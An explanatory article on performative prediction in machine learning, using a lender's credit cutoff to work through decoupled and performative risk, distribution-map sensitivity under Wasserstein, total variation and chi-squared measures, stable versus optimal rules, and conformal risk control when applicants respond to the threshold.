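# How losses and risks respond when a deployed decision rule changes the data it is judged on

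## How does using a decision rule change the data it is judged on?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine learning theory that deals with models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, a bank acts on its predictions of loan defaults, and the people who want loans respond. In ordinary theory, the population is fixed, so a rule that does well on a sample from it should do about as well on the next case. That assumption fits rainfall prediction better than it fits loan defaults.

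Suppose a lender gives each applicant a risk score between 0 (safest) and 1, and approves everyone whose reported score is at most some cutoff c. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) write this rule with a threshold λ, where c = 1 − λ, so a larger λ means a stricter lender. If the lender moves the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5, applicants scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 now get loans, but the applicants themselves may also change.

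Some people change what they report. Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, against an average delinquency rate of 20%. Among applicants with unverified assets, the gap was more than 40 points. This is an association, and a round number isn't the same as a lender's cutoff, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if people aim at thresholds. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a test of decision rules designed to withstand such gaming. Researchers built a smartphone app that imitated Kenyan "digital credit" services, which score people on how they use their phones, and gave it to 1,557 subjects.

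A decision rule can also change who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a market in which higher interest rates deter low-risk borrowers most, leaving a riskier pool for the next round of training. The loan itself can change the borrower too. In the lending model in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026), credit may make default less likely by giving the borrower cash to work with, or more likely by adding to the borrower's debts. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) models the expected change in a person's credit score after the lender selects them.

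The cutoff also determines which outcomes the lender learns, since only approved applicants have a loan to repay. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that a single round of retraining on approved applicants alone can produce a model as far from the full-data answer as the range of permitted models allows. This problem is separate from behaviour change, since their example shows that the lender's information about the population can get worse even if the population stays the same.

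### Loss, risk and the distribution map

A loss is the penalty on one case. For the lender, let the loss be 1 when it approves someone who then defaults, and 0 otherwise. Risk is the average loss over a population, so the lender's risk is the share of all applicants who get a loan and default on it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, added the device on which the rest of the theory hangs, the distribution map D(·). For each threshold λ, D(λ) is the distribution of cases, features and outcomes together, that arises once the lender deploys λ. A performative shift is any change in the data that comes from deploying a rule. (For a model with many adjustable numbers, a parameter vector θ takes the place of λ.) Risk now depends on two thresholds, the one that produced the data and the one under evaluation:

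R(λ, λ′) = E[ℓ(z; λ′)], with the case z drawn from D(λ).

This is the decoupled risk. Its first argument is the threshold that determines the data, though some papers reverse the order. When the two thresholds are equal, it becomes the performative risk, R(λ) = R(λ, λ), which is the risk a rule incurs in use.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reported scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the lender does, and that an applicant with reported score x would default on a loan with probability 0.4x + 0.2c under cutoff c. The 0.4x term reflects the ordinary link between higher scores and more defaults, and the 0.2c term reflects how applicants respond to the cutoff. When the lender approves nobody, applicants gain nothing by understating their risk. As loans get easier to obtain, more people find it worth doing, so the default probability at each reported score rises. Summing over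 approved applicants gives cutoff c′ a risk of 0.2c′² + 0.2cc′ on data produced under cutoff c.

At c = 0.4 (λ = 0.6), the lender's performative risk is 0.064. The lender considers loosening the cutoff to 0.5 and tests the new cutoff on its existing applicants. To do this, it must know how the people it rejected would have repaid, perhaps from their loans elsewhere, which is difficult in practice. The test gives R(0.6, 0.5) = 0.09. When the lender deploys the new cutoff, the applicants adjust and the risk becomes R(0.5) = 0.10. Approving more people accounts for 0.026 of the total rise of 0.036, and the change in the applicants accounts for the other 0.010.

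Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, write the same split in general form:

R(λ′) = R(λ, λ′) + [R(λ′, λ′) − R(λ, λ′)].

Making R(λ, λ′) small means fitting the current data, which they call learning. The bracketed term is the effect of moving the population, which they call steering. For the lender, this term is positive and raises its risk. A large platform that can shift its users' habits might make the term negative, lowering its risk without getting better at predicting anyone.

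*The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2025) plots the decoupled risk as a surface over two axes, one for the model under evaluation and one for the model that produced the data. Performative risk lies along the diagonal, where the two models are the same. Training moves a point along the model axis, off the diagonal. Deployment then moves it along the data axis, back to the diagonal. A developer who looks only at training results sees only the first of these moves.

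The distribution map, D(θ), isolates the effect of the decision rule from changes that would have happened anyway. A recession, for example, raises defaults under every cutoff. Research on "concept drift" studies shifts of that kind along with all others. Perdomo and colleagues compare D(θ) to the result of an intervention that sets the model's parameters and leaves everything else alone, and they require that the same model produce the same data whenever it is deployed. That makes the mathematics manageable, but it also means that nobody can infer D from a before-and-after comparison alone. If defaults rise by a percentage point in the year after the cutoff moves, the lender doesn't yet know how much of the rise the cutoff caused. Historical records are little help because, as *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out, the usual credit datasets are snapshots taken under one fixed acceptance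 rule, so they don't show how the data respond when the rule changes.

### Measuring how far the data move

Any bound on the effect of a small change in the threshold needs some assumption that small changes have small effects. The usual one is a Lipschitz condition, which says that a function's output moves by at most a constant times the movement of its input:

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ C · |a − b|.

With C = 0.2, moving the threshold by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.02. A function with a jump fails this condition no matter how large C is, because an arbitrarily small change in the input can cross the jump.

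Any limit on how much the data move has to be stated using a distance between distributions, and the literature mostly uses two. One of them, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If 10 applicants in 100 lower their reported score by 0.05 and the rest change nothing, the distance is 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose those same 10 applicants land on scores that nobody reported before. The probability of the event "this score is one of the new values" then rises from 0 to 0.10, so the distance is 0.10.

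The same behaviour therefore looks twenty times larger by one measure than by the other, and the gap can be much larger. If all 100 applicants lowered their scores by 0.0001, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.0001, but total variation could reach its maximum of 1, because every new score might differ from all the old ones. Total variation depends only on how many people move. Wasserstein distance also depends on how far they move, and on the units used. If one applicant in 100 overstates savings by $50,000, that adds $500 to the distance.

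In the lending example, the two distances happen to be equal. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 doesn't change the scores, but it raises every applicant's default probability by 0.02. This means 2 in every 100 applicants default instead of repaying, so with repayment coded as 0 and default as 1, both distances are 0.02.

A Lipschitz condition on the distribution map bounds the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) by a constant times the distance between θ and θ′. Perdomo and colleagues use Wasserstein-1 distance, which suits losses that vary smoothly with the data, and call the constant ε. Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation, which suits yes-or-no events such as whether a prediction was wrong, and call the constant L. Both constants equal 0.2 in the example.

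### Stable rules and optimal rules

A lender that counted only losses from defaults would approve nobody, so finding the best cutoff also requires counting the income it loses by refusing loans. Suppose each approved loan earns 0.3 up front and each default costs 1. On data produced under cutoff c, the lender should then approve everyone whose default probability is below 0.3, so the new cutoff c′ satisfies 0.4c′ + 0.2c = 0.3.

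At c = 0.5 this equation returns 0.5. The cutoff is the best one for the data it produces, and a lender that retrains has no reason to move. Perdomo and colleagues call such a rule performatively stable. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all:

- stable: θ_PS minimises R(θ_PS, θ) over θ, with the data held at D(θ_PS);
- optimal: θ_PO minimises R(θ, θ) over θ, with the data moving along with the rule.

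The lender's optimal cutoff is 0.375, well below the stable one. The lender earns about 0.056 per applicant there, against 0.050 at the stable cutoff. But a lender using 0.5 that tested 0.375 on its present applicants would see earnings fall to 0.047, and would probably drop the idea. The test includes the business lost by tightening but can't include the improvement in applicants' reports, which only happens after the cutoff changes.

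The optimal rule can also give less accurate probabilities than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. A feature X takes the value 1 or −1, the coin comes up heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error, has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = 1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, but heads comes up 77% of the time. Its average squared error is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A credit model with this property might minimise the risk and still be undesirable.

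Stability has the practical advantage that one can check it by collecting data under the current rule, finding the best rule for those data, and seeing whether it is the same rule. Checking optimality requires knowing how every other rule would perform on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers because the data there never give a reason to change the model, though a better one may exist. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data respond to the rule and on the shape of the loss.

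### Where the framework came from

Economists studied this problem first. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it forecast, making economic forecasting impossible by statistical means alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. If the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, and both lie in a bounded range, at least one forecast comes true after publication, and that forecast is essentially a stable point.

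Machine learning researchers came to this problem by studying people who try to cheat classifiers. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set up a game in which one player, "Jury", designs a classifier and the other, "Contestant", changes their own features in response before Jury classifies them. Jury wants to be right about the original features. The framework that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 includes this game as a special case. It requires no assumptions about the effort or expense of changing features, or about whether anyone is cheating, only about how sensitive the data are to the model.

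In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey later work on several lenders competing for the same customers, on populations that adjust gradually (applicants may need years to learn how a lending model works, while drivers may respond to a route planner within hours), and on links to reinforcement learning, fairness and collective action by users. They wonder whether the definition has become too broad to be useful, but their complaint about evidence seems more serious. They know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world, and most experiments add a simulated response to a fixed dataset, very often one of credit histories.

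### What a guarantee on risk means

A lender rarely knows its risk exactly, even when the data don't change, because it has only a sample. Risk control is a family of methods that use a sample to choose a threshold that keeps the true risk under a limit, however good or bad the underlying model is. The user picks a risk limit α and sets aside calibration data, which are labelled cases not used in training.

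In the version by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, the loss must never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and no single loss may exceed some maximum B. With n calibration cases and average calibration loss R̂(λ), the method picks the loosest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra term treats the next case as if it were as bad as possible. A lender with 999 calibration cases and a limit of 10% may therefore accept at most 99 bad loans among them. Conformal prediction, the older method that this one extends, is the special case in which the rule outputs a set of possible answers, the loss is 1 when the set misses the true answer, and α is the permitted miss rate.

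This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, which is weaker than it may sound. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on finding polyps in medical images, with a limit of 0.1 on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data the risk averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114, so a good many single splits must have come out above the limit. Li and colleagues ask for something stricter. The user also names a failure probability δ, and the chosen threshold λ̂ must satisfy

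P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

That requires a wider margin. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives a margin of about 0.039. A lender with a 10% limit could therefore proceed only if its calibration loss were about 6% or less.

Both kinds of guarantee for fixed data assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal methods require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case together doesn't change their joint probability. Deployment breaks this condition because the calibration cases come from D(λ), the applicants under the old cutoff, while the new case comes from D(λ′).

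If the lender at c = 0.4, with its original loss of 1 per bad loan, had unlimited calibration data, it would have no sampling error. A 10% risk limit would then let it loosen the cutoff to about 0.53, where the risk on its present applicants, R(0.6, 0.47), is 9.9%. Once it deploys that cutoff, the risk is R(0.47, 0.47), or 11.2%. More calibration data of the same kind would not help, because the lender already knows R(0.6, 0.47) exactly but needs R(0.47, 0.47).

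## How far can the risk move when the threshold moves a little?

A lender that moves from threshold λ to λ′ wants to know R(λ′) − R(λ), the change in its performative risk. The split of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with the current risk R(λ) subtracted from both sides, divides this change into two parts:

R(λ′) − R(λ) = [R(λ, λ′) − R(λ, λ)] + [R(λ′, λ′) − R(λ, λ′)].

In the first bracket, the rule part, only the rule changes and the data stay as they were under λ. In the second, the data part, only the data change and the rule stays at λ′. The equation is true for any loss and any population, so it becomes useful only with a bound on each part.

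Suppose that on any fixed data the risk changes by at most K per unit of threshold. This K is the loss slope. Suppose also that, for any fixed rule, the change in the data moves the risk by at most γ per unit of threshold. This γ is the risk sensitivity. The rule part is then at most K|λ′ − λ| in size and the data part at most γ|λ′ − λ|, so

|R(λ′) − R(λ)| ≤ (K + γ) · |λ′ − λ|.

With K = 1 and γ = 0.5, moving the threshold by 0.02 can't move the risk by more than 0.03.

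In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) prove the same result for a whole parameter vector. Their constant is K + εL, where ε is the Wasserstein sensitivity and L is the most that the loss on a case can change per unit of change in the case. The product εL takes the place of γ, and other distances between distributions give other values for this term. A proof in *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) also takes these two steps, using a Wasserstein distance for the data step and the Lipschitz constant of the loss for the model step.

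The bound limits how far the risk moves, but it doesn't show where the risk is lowest. The slopes of the decoupled risk in its two arguments add up to the slope of the performative risk, but curvature doesn't add up this way. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the decoupled risk can be convex in each argument while the performative risk is not. For example, −λλ′ is a straight line in either threshold when the other stays fixed, but setting λ′ = λ gives −λ², which curves downward.

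### An increase that the old data miss

In this example, a lender's applicants have true risk scores f distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and an applicant with score f defaults with probability f. The loss is again 1 for each bad loan. These applicants respond to the cutoff c more sharply than those in the first example. Everyone with a true score of at most c + 0.1 lowers their reported score by 0.1, or to zero if their true score is below 0.1. Everyone else reports honestly, since taking off 0.1 wouldn't get them a loan. Lowering a reported score doesn't change the applicant's chance of default. Li and colleagues simulate applicants the same way on a public credit dataset, with a reduction of 0.3.

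At a cutoff of 0.40, everyone with a true score up to 0.50 gets a loan. Adding up their default probabilities gives a risk of 0.50²/2 = 0.125. At any cutoff c up to 0.9, the risk is (c + 0.1)²/2.

Now the lender considers raising the cutoff to 0.45 and tests the change on its existing applicants. Those with true scores up to 0.50 reported 0.40 or less, and the others reported more than 0.50. Nobody reported a score between 0.40 and 0.45, so the new cutoff would approve the same people. The test gives R(0.60, 0.55) = 0.125, the same as the current risk.

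When the lender deploys the new cutoff, applicants with true scores between 0.50 and 0.55 lower their scores by 0.1, which is now enough to get them a loan. The risk rises to 0.55²/2, or about 0.151. The rule part is zero, so the whole increase of 0.026 is the data part.

In the first example, the old data showed 0.026 of the total 0.036 rise, so a lender could at least see the direction of the change. Here the old data show none of it. Missing repayment records don't explain this, because the test approves nobody new and the lender already knows how everyone in it repaid. An alert analyst might notice the empty stretch between 0.40 and 0.50 and suspect that people are aiming at the cutoff, but the risk estimate itself would give no reason to suspect it.

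### The same change in the other order

One can also change the data first and the rule second:

R(λ′) − R(λ) = [R(λ′, λ) − R(λ, λ)] + [R(λ′, λ′) − R(λ′, λ)].

Suppose applicants hear of the new cutoff and adjust their reports while the lender still uses the old one. People with true scores between 0.50 and 0.55 report between 0.40 and 0.45, and the lender still turns them down, so the data part is zero. Then the lender raises the cutoff and accepts them, so the rule part is 0.026.

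| | Risk of cutoff 0.40 | Risk of cutoff 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Data produced under 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Data produced under 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.151 |

An extra applicant gets a loan only if the applicant lowers the report and the lender accepts the lowered score, so the whole increase occurs when the second of these changes happens.

Banks face this problem when they explain why a loss forecast differs from the previous one. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual practice of switching inputs from old to new one at a time, first the portfolio, then the economic scenario, and so on. The increments always add up to the total change, but each input's share depends on the order of the switches. One remedy they examine is to average each input's share over all possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from cooperative game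 theory. For the lender, this would assign 0.013 each to the rule and the applicants.

That is a fair way to describe a past change, but it doesn't help a lender decide whether to make one, because the bottom row of the table requires data that exist only after applicants respond to the new cutoff. Before deployment, the lender has only the top row, so it has to account for the rule change first and then find a limit on how much the data will change in response.

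This determines what γ has to cover. Suppose an analyst holds the rule at 0.40 and asks how its risk changes as the data move from those produced under 0.40 to those produced under 0.45. The answer is zero. If the analyst then set γ = 0 and combined it with the measured rule part, also zero, the bound would "prove" that the risk can't rise. The mistake is that the data part in the original split evaluates the data under the new rule. Since the new rule could be any rule, the condition must hold for all of them:

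|R(λ₁, λ) − R(λ₂, λ)| ≤ γ · |λ₁ − λ₂| for every λ₁, λ₂ and λ.

Li and colleagues build their guarantee on an assumption of this kind, and they too require it for every λ.

In the lending example, γ = 1 is enough. If we hold any rule fixed and raise the cutoff that applicants respond to by h, only applicants whose true scores lie in a band of width h change their reports. Because scores are uniform, they make up at most a share h of all applicants. Even if the fixed rule approved all of them and they all defaulted, the risk would rise by at most h. No smaller constant works over the whole range, because when the cutoff is close to 0.9, the applicants in the band are almost certain to default.

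Li and colleagues use similar reasoning to get a value for their simulation. They multiply the share of applicants who default by the highest density of scores among defaulters. This gives ½ × 2 = 1 again in the lending example and 0.432 × 3.20 ≈ 1.38 on their credit data.

### What measuring the rule part is worth

The lender doesn't need K if it can measure R(λ, λ′) directly. The limits on the new risk are then

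R(λ, λ′) − γ|λ′ − λ| ≤ R(λ′) ≤ R(λ, λ′) + γ|λ′ − λ|.

Jagadeesan and colleagues call these performative confidence bounds. For the move from 0.40 to 0.45 with γ = 1, the bounds on the new risk are 0.075 and 0.175, and the true value is 0.151. A lender that knew only its current risk would have to use K + γ in place of γ. K = 1 is also enough in this example, so that lender's bounds would be 0.025 and 0.225, twice as far apart.

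Every earlier deployment gives another pair of limits, and the lender can keep the tightest lower and upper limits. Suppose it once used a cutoff of 0.50 and kept the records. On those data, a cutoff of 0.45 has a risk of 0.151, so the new risk must lie between 0.101 and 0.201. Combining this with the first pair narrows the range to 0.101 to 0.175, provided applicants would respond to 0.50 today as they did then. If the lender had tried cutoffs 0.1 apart across the whole range, it could estimate the risk of any untried cutoff to within 0.05γ, because a tried cutoff would always be within 0.05.

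Dropping K also allows the risk to be a very irregular function of the rule, with jumps, because the lender can compute that irregularity instead of bounding it. If the data don't respond to the rule at all, γ is zero and the lender can learn the risk of every rule from a single deployment, apart from sampling error.

For many loosenings, though, the lender can't measure the risk exactly from the old data. Suppose it loosens the threshold from 0.40 to 0.55. On the old data, this approves the 5% of applicants with true scores between 0.50 and 0.55, who reported honestly and were turned down. Their outcomes are missing, so the selective labels problem returns. Valdrighi and colleagues replace each missing loss with a worst-case figure based on a range for the probability of the outcome. The same idea works here. If the lender is confident that between 40% and 70% of these applicants would default,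 R(0.60, 0.45) lies between 0.145 and 0.160.

That uncertainty is small compared with the data part. The true risk after deploying a cutoff of 0.55 is 0.211, so the forecast would be about 0.06 too low even with perfect knowledge of the rejected applicants.

### Local slopes and the worst case

The value γ = 1 comes from cutoffs at the far end of the range, which the lender does not plan to use. Near a cutoff of 0.40, the marginal applicant has a true score of 0.50, so the risk rises by 0.5 per unit of cutoff. Between 0.40 and 0.45, the slope is at most 0.55. Using 0.55 instead of 1 lowers the limit on the data part from 0.05 to 0.0275, close to the actual 0.026.

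The main obstacle to using the local slope is that the lender can't calculate it from current data alone. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) write the slope of the performative risk as the sum of a rule slope and a data slope. They estimate the rule slope by averaging the gradient of the loss over the current sample. For the data slope, they assume a known family of distributions, such as normal distributions whose mean depends on the model, and compare data from past deployments to see how the mean moves. This requires at least as many past comparisons as the model has parameters, which is feasible for a single cutoff but infeasible for a large neural network.

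Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues note that the rule slope is zero at a stable point, while at an optimal point the rule slope and the data slope cancel. In the first example, a lender that has finished retraining is at the stable cutoff of 0.5. In its own data, a small change in the cutoff appears to leave earnings unchanged, but loosening the cutoff loses earnings at a rate of 0.1 per unit, all of it through the applicants' response. At the optimal cutoff of 0.375, loosening gains 0.075 per unit through the rule and loses 0.075 through the data.

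The slopes can also depend on the direction of the move. In this example, a lender that tightens the cutoff from 0.40 to 0.35 can predict the new risk, 0.101, exactly from the old data. The data part, which accounts for the whole change in risk when the lender loosens the cutoff, is zero when it tightens. A lender that had checked its forecasts only against past tightenings might reasonably but wrongly conclude that its applicants don't respond to the cutoff.

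A worst-case constant avoids these problems, but it can require more margin than necessary. Li and colleagues use 1.38 as their upper limit on γ and suggest that the "true" value may lie between 0.2 and 0.5, because their procedure starts to exceed the allowed failure rate when γ is set in that range. If they are right, the worst-case constant makes the margin for the data part roughly three to seven times as large as the applicants' behaviour warrants.

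*Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2021) uses an intermediate condition, which compares the data under each decision with the data at one reference point rather than comparing every pair of decisions. This condition is stricter than the usual one near that point and looser far from it. It seems a better fit for a lender that plans to stay near 0.40 and isn't concerned with what happens at 0.9. But according to the paper, its conditions may be hard to check in practice.

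A local slope also has to hold over the whole distance the lender moves the threshold. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues plotted the decoupled risk for a small neural network on credit data and found a much rougher surface than in their textbook example. The slope at one point on such a surface may not predict the slope a short distance away.

### Why small steps don't shrink the total

Moving the threshold in smaller steps does not lower the limit on how much the data part can add in total. Suppose a lender raises its threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 in five steps of 0.01, with γ = 1. The data part can add up to 0.01 at each step, or 0.05 in total, the same as for a single jump. In general, N steps of size d/N give a total of N × γd/N = γd, however large N is. If the lender moves back and forth on the way, the total is larger because it counts the whole distance travelled.

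The final true risk is 0.151 by either route. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the population in the basic framework has no memory, so moving the threshold gradually can't accustom applicants to the change or weaken their response.

Smaller steps do help a little when the lender knows the local slopes. Applying the highest slope within each step, which rises from 0.51 to 0.55, gives a total of 0.0265 for the data part, compared with 0.0275 for one jump. The total is lower because the lender knows the slopes in more detail.

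Sampling error, by contrast, is a reason to prefer fewer, larger shifts. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) analyses a model that adapts to a series of gradually shifting datasets, though the model doesn't cause the shifts. With T shifts of size Δ and n cases at each stage, the bound on the final error grows with TΔ plus a sampling term proportional to T√(log(1/δ)/n), where δ is the failure probability. Halving the size of the shifts and doubling their number leaves TΔ unchanged but doubles the sampling term, unless each stage also gets more data.

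Even this additive growth improves on earlier theory. According to *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023), the error bound in a previous analysis grew at every step by a factor that works out to at least 2, so ten steps could increase it a thousandfold.

Small steps do let the lender stop and measure the risk. After moving from 0.40 to 0.41, the lender would find a risk of 0.130, below the limit of 0.135. It could then start the next step from the measured figure, so that only the effect of the next 0.01 move would be unknown. If the result looked bad, it could go back to 0.40.

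## Which conditions keep the risk from jumping, and when do they fail?

Every bound on the data part needs a value for the risk sensitivity γ. Theorists usually derive one from two assumptions, one about how far the data move and one about how the loss depends on the data. Four versions of this are common, and all of them aim at the inequality that defines γ,

|R(λ₁, λ) − R(λ₂, λ)| ≤ γ · |λ₁ − λ₂|,

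for every rule λ. If no finite γ satisfies it, the risk of some rule on the data can change out of all proportion to the change in the threshold.

### Wasserstein distance and a Lipschitz loss

Perdomo and colleagues require that

W₁(D(λ₁), D(λ₂)) ≤ ε · |λ₁ − λ₂|,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance. To turn this into a bound on the risk, the loss must also be Lipschitz in the data, so that |ℓ(z; λ) − ℓ(z′; λ)| ≤ G · ‖z − z′‖ for some constant G. The inequality then holds with γ = Gε. Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, prove this as a lemma.

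The proof uses Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem which says that the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions P and Q equals

W₁(P, Q) = sup { E_P[g] − E_Q[g] : g is Lipschitz with constant 1 }.

In other words, the distance is the largest gap that any function of slope at most 1 can show between the two averages. Hold a rule λ fixed and take g(z) = ℓ(z; λ)/G, which has slope at most 1. Then

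[R(λ₁, λ) − R(λ₂, λ)]/G ≤ W₁(D(λ₁), D(λ₂)) ≤ ε · |λ₁ − λ₂|.

Multiplying by G gives the bound, and swapping λ₁ and λ₂ gives it for the absolute value.

We can also prove the bound by pairing each case under λ₁ with a case under λ₂ so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. That smallest average is W₁. Within each pair the losses differ by at most G times the distance, so the average losses differ by at most G · W₁. By duality, some function with slope G attains this bound. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, therefore state the result as an equivalence: a map has sensitivity ε exactly when the average of every function with slope G moves by at most Gε per unit. So an analyst who knows only G and ε can't use a constant smaller than Gε, though the true γ for a particular loss may be much smaller.

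In the first lending example, reported scores stay the same and only the outcomes change, with ε = 0.2. If we pair applicants with the same score, their losses differ by at most 1, when one repays and the other defaults, so γ = 0.2. The exact figure for a rule with cutoff c′ is 0.2c′. The bound is therefore exact for a lender that approves everyone, and 2.5 times the exact figure at a cutoff of 0.4.

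The requirement on the loss excludes some ordinary cases. Squared error, for example, has no finite G if the data are unbounded, because its slope grows with the error. Li and Wai note that the requirement can be hard to verify, especially if one wants a small constant.

### Why a yes/no loss breaks this bound

For an applicant who will default, the lender's loss jumps from 1 to 0 as the reported score passes the cutoff, so no finite G exists.

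Suppose 10% of applicants report a score of 0.4005 when the cutoff is 0.40, and all of them will default. They then lower their reports by 0.001, to 0.3995. The Wasserstein distance between the old and new data is only 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001, but the loss on each of them goes from 0 to 1, so the risk rises by 0.10. If they had moved from 0.40005 to 0.39995, the distance would be a tenth as large and the risk would rise by the same amount. A distribution map can therefore satisfy the Wasserstein condition with a tiny ε while the risk of a fixed rule jumps.

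One fix is to assume that applicants don't cluster near the cutoff. Suppose any score interval of width w contains at most a share Cw of them, so C caps the density. If, in addition, no applicant's score moves by more than s · |λ₁ − λ₂|, only applicants within that distance of the cutoff can cross it. Then γ = Cs, provided the outcomes themselves don't change.

Both assumptions are necessary, because the Wasserstein condition limits only the average movement. With scores spread evenly (C = 1), suppose that a threshold change of 0.0001 leads the 1% of applicants just above some cutoff to lower their reports by 0.01. The average movement is 0.0001, which is consistent with ε = 1. But all of these applicants cross the cutoff, so the risk can rise by 0.01, a hundred times the change in the threshold. If the threshold changed by 0.000001, 0.1% of applicants could move by 0.001, and the risk could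 rise by a thousand times the change. In general, a density cap keeps the share that crosses at or below √(2C · W₁), so the risk has no jumps, but its slope can still be infinite.

A density cap is also least plausible near the decision threshold, where it matters most. Garmaise's mortgage borrowers bunched just past round-number thresholds, which is the pattern the assumption excludes. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by capping the density of scores before anyone responds, then assuming that a threshold change affects only people in a band as wide as the change. They took the cap, 3.20, from a 20-bin histogram, which would flatten a spike narrower than a bin.

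Another repair is to replace the loss's jump at the cutoff with a ramp of width w, which has slope 1/w. Li and colleagues use a ramp 0.0002 wide because their theorem assumes that the loss is continuous in the threshold. A ramp that narrow would be a poor way to get γ from Wasserstein distance, since G would be 5,000. In the example where applicants lower their reports by 0.1 to get under the cutoff, ε is 0.1, so γ would come out as 500 when the true value is 1.

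A ramp 0.1 wide would bring γ down to 1, but the lender would be controlling a different loss. A defaulter who reports exactly the cutoff would count as half a bad loan, and one who reports 0.04 above it would count as a tenth of one, even though the lender turns that applicant down. The lender could make the smoothed loss match the expected loss from its actual decisions by approving applicants near the cutoff at random, with probabilities that follow the ramp. Two nearly identical applicants might then get different decisions, and a regulator may object to that.

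### Total variation distance and a bounded loss

The remaining repair is to measure how many people move and ignore how far. The condition becomes

TV(D(λ₁), D(λ₂)) ≤ L · |λ₁ − λ₂|,

and the loss only has to lie between 0 and some maximum B. This gives γ = BL. The change in risk is the sum, over all possible cases, of the loss times the change in probability. The cases that become more likely gain a total probability equal to the total variation distance, and each contributes a loss of at most B. The cases that become less likely can only lower the total. Li and Wai have a constant of 2ℓ_max in place of B because they allow losses anywhere between −ℓ_max and ℓ_max.

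Nothing here depends on slope, so a yes/no loss causes no difficulty, and B = 1. When the cluster of 10% crosses the cutoff, the total variation distance is 0.10 however short the step, and the risk rises by the same amount. In the example where applicants lower their reports by 0.1, a small rise of h in the cutoff moves a share h of applicants to scores that nobody reported before. That gives L = 1 and hence γ = 1, which matches the direct count of affected applicants.

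The opposite failure occurs when many people share exactly the same value. If every applicant has a score of 0.30 and all the scores fall by 0.0001, the total variation distance is 1, but the lender's risk doesn't change if the cutoff is 0.40. If the common score drifts with the threshold, no finite L exists. The same problem arises if only 5% of applicants share one exact value that moves with the threshold, because the distance is then at least 0.05 for every change, however small.

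The loss must also have a cap, B. A cap is easy to set when the loss is a count of bad loans. It is harder to set when the loss is measured in money, where B is the largest amount the lender could lose on one borrower and may be far above the typical loss.

### Chi-squared divergence and neural networks

For a neural network, it is doubtful whether the distance between parameter vectors is the right measure of change in the first place. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters but leaves every prediction the same, and applicants have no reason to respond to that. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on the prediction function f. They measure the change in the data by the chi-squared divergence,

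χ²(P, Q) = ∫ (p − q)²/q,

where p and q are the densities of P and Q. Their condition is

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε_χ · ‖f − f′‖²,

where ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, taken over the population as it was before any deployment.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average loss of a fixed rule changes by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of its loss under D(f). If the loss lies between 0 and B, its standard deviation is at most B/2, so the risk changes by at most (B/2)√ε_χ per unit of change in the predictions. The first bound also holds for an unbounded loss, as long as its standard deviation is finite. For their main result, which concerns retraining, Mofakhami and colleagues assume that the loss is strongly convex in the prediction and has a bounded gradient. Squared error on bounded predictions meets both conditions, even though it isn't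 convex in a neural network's parameters.

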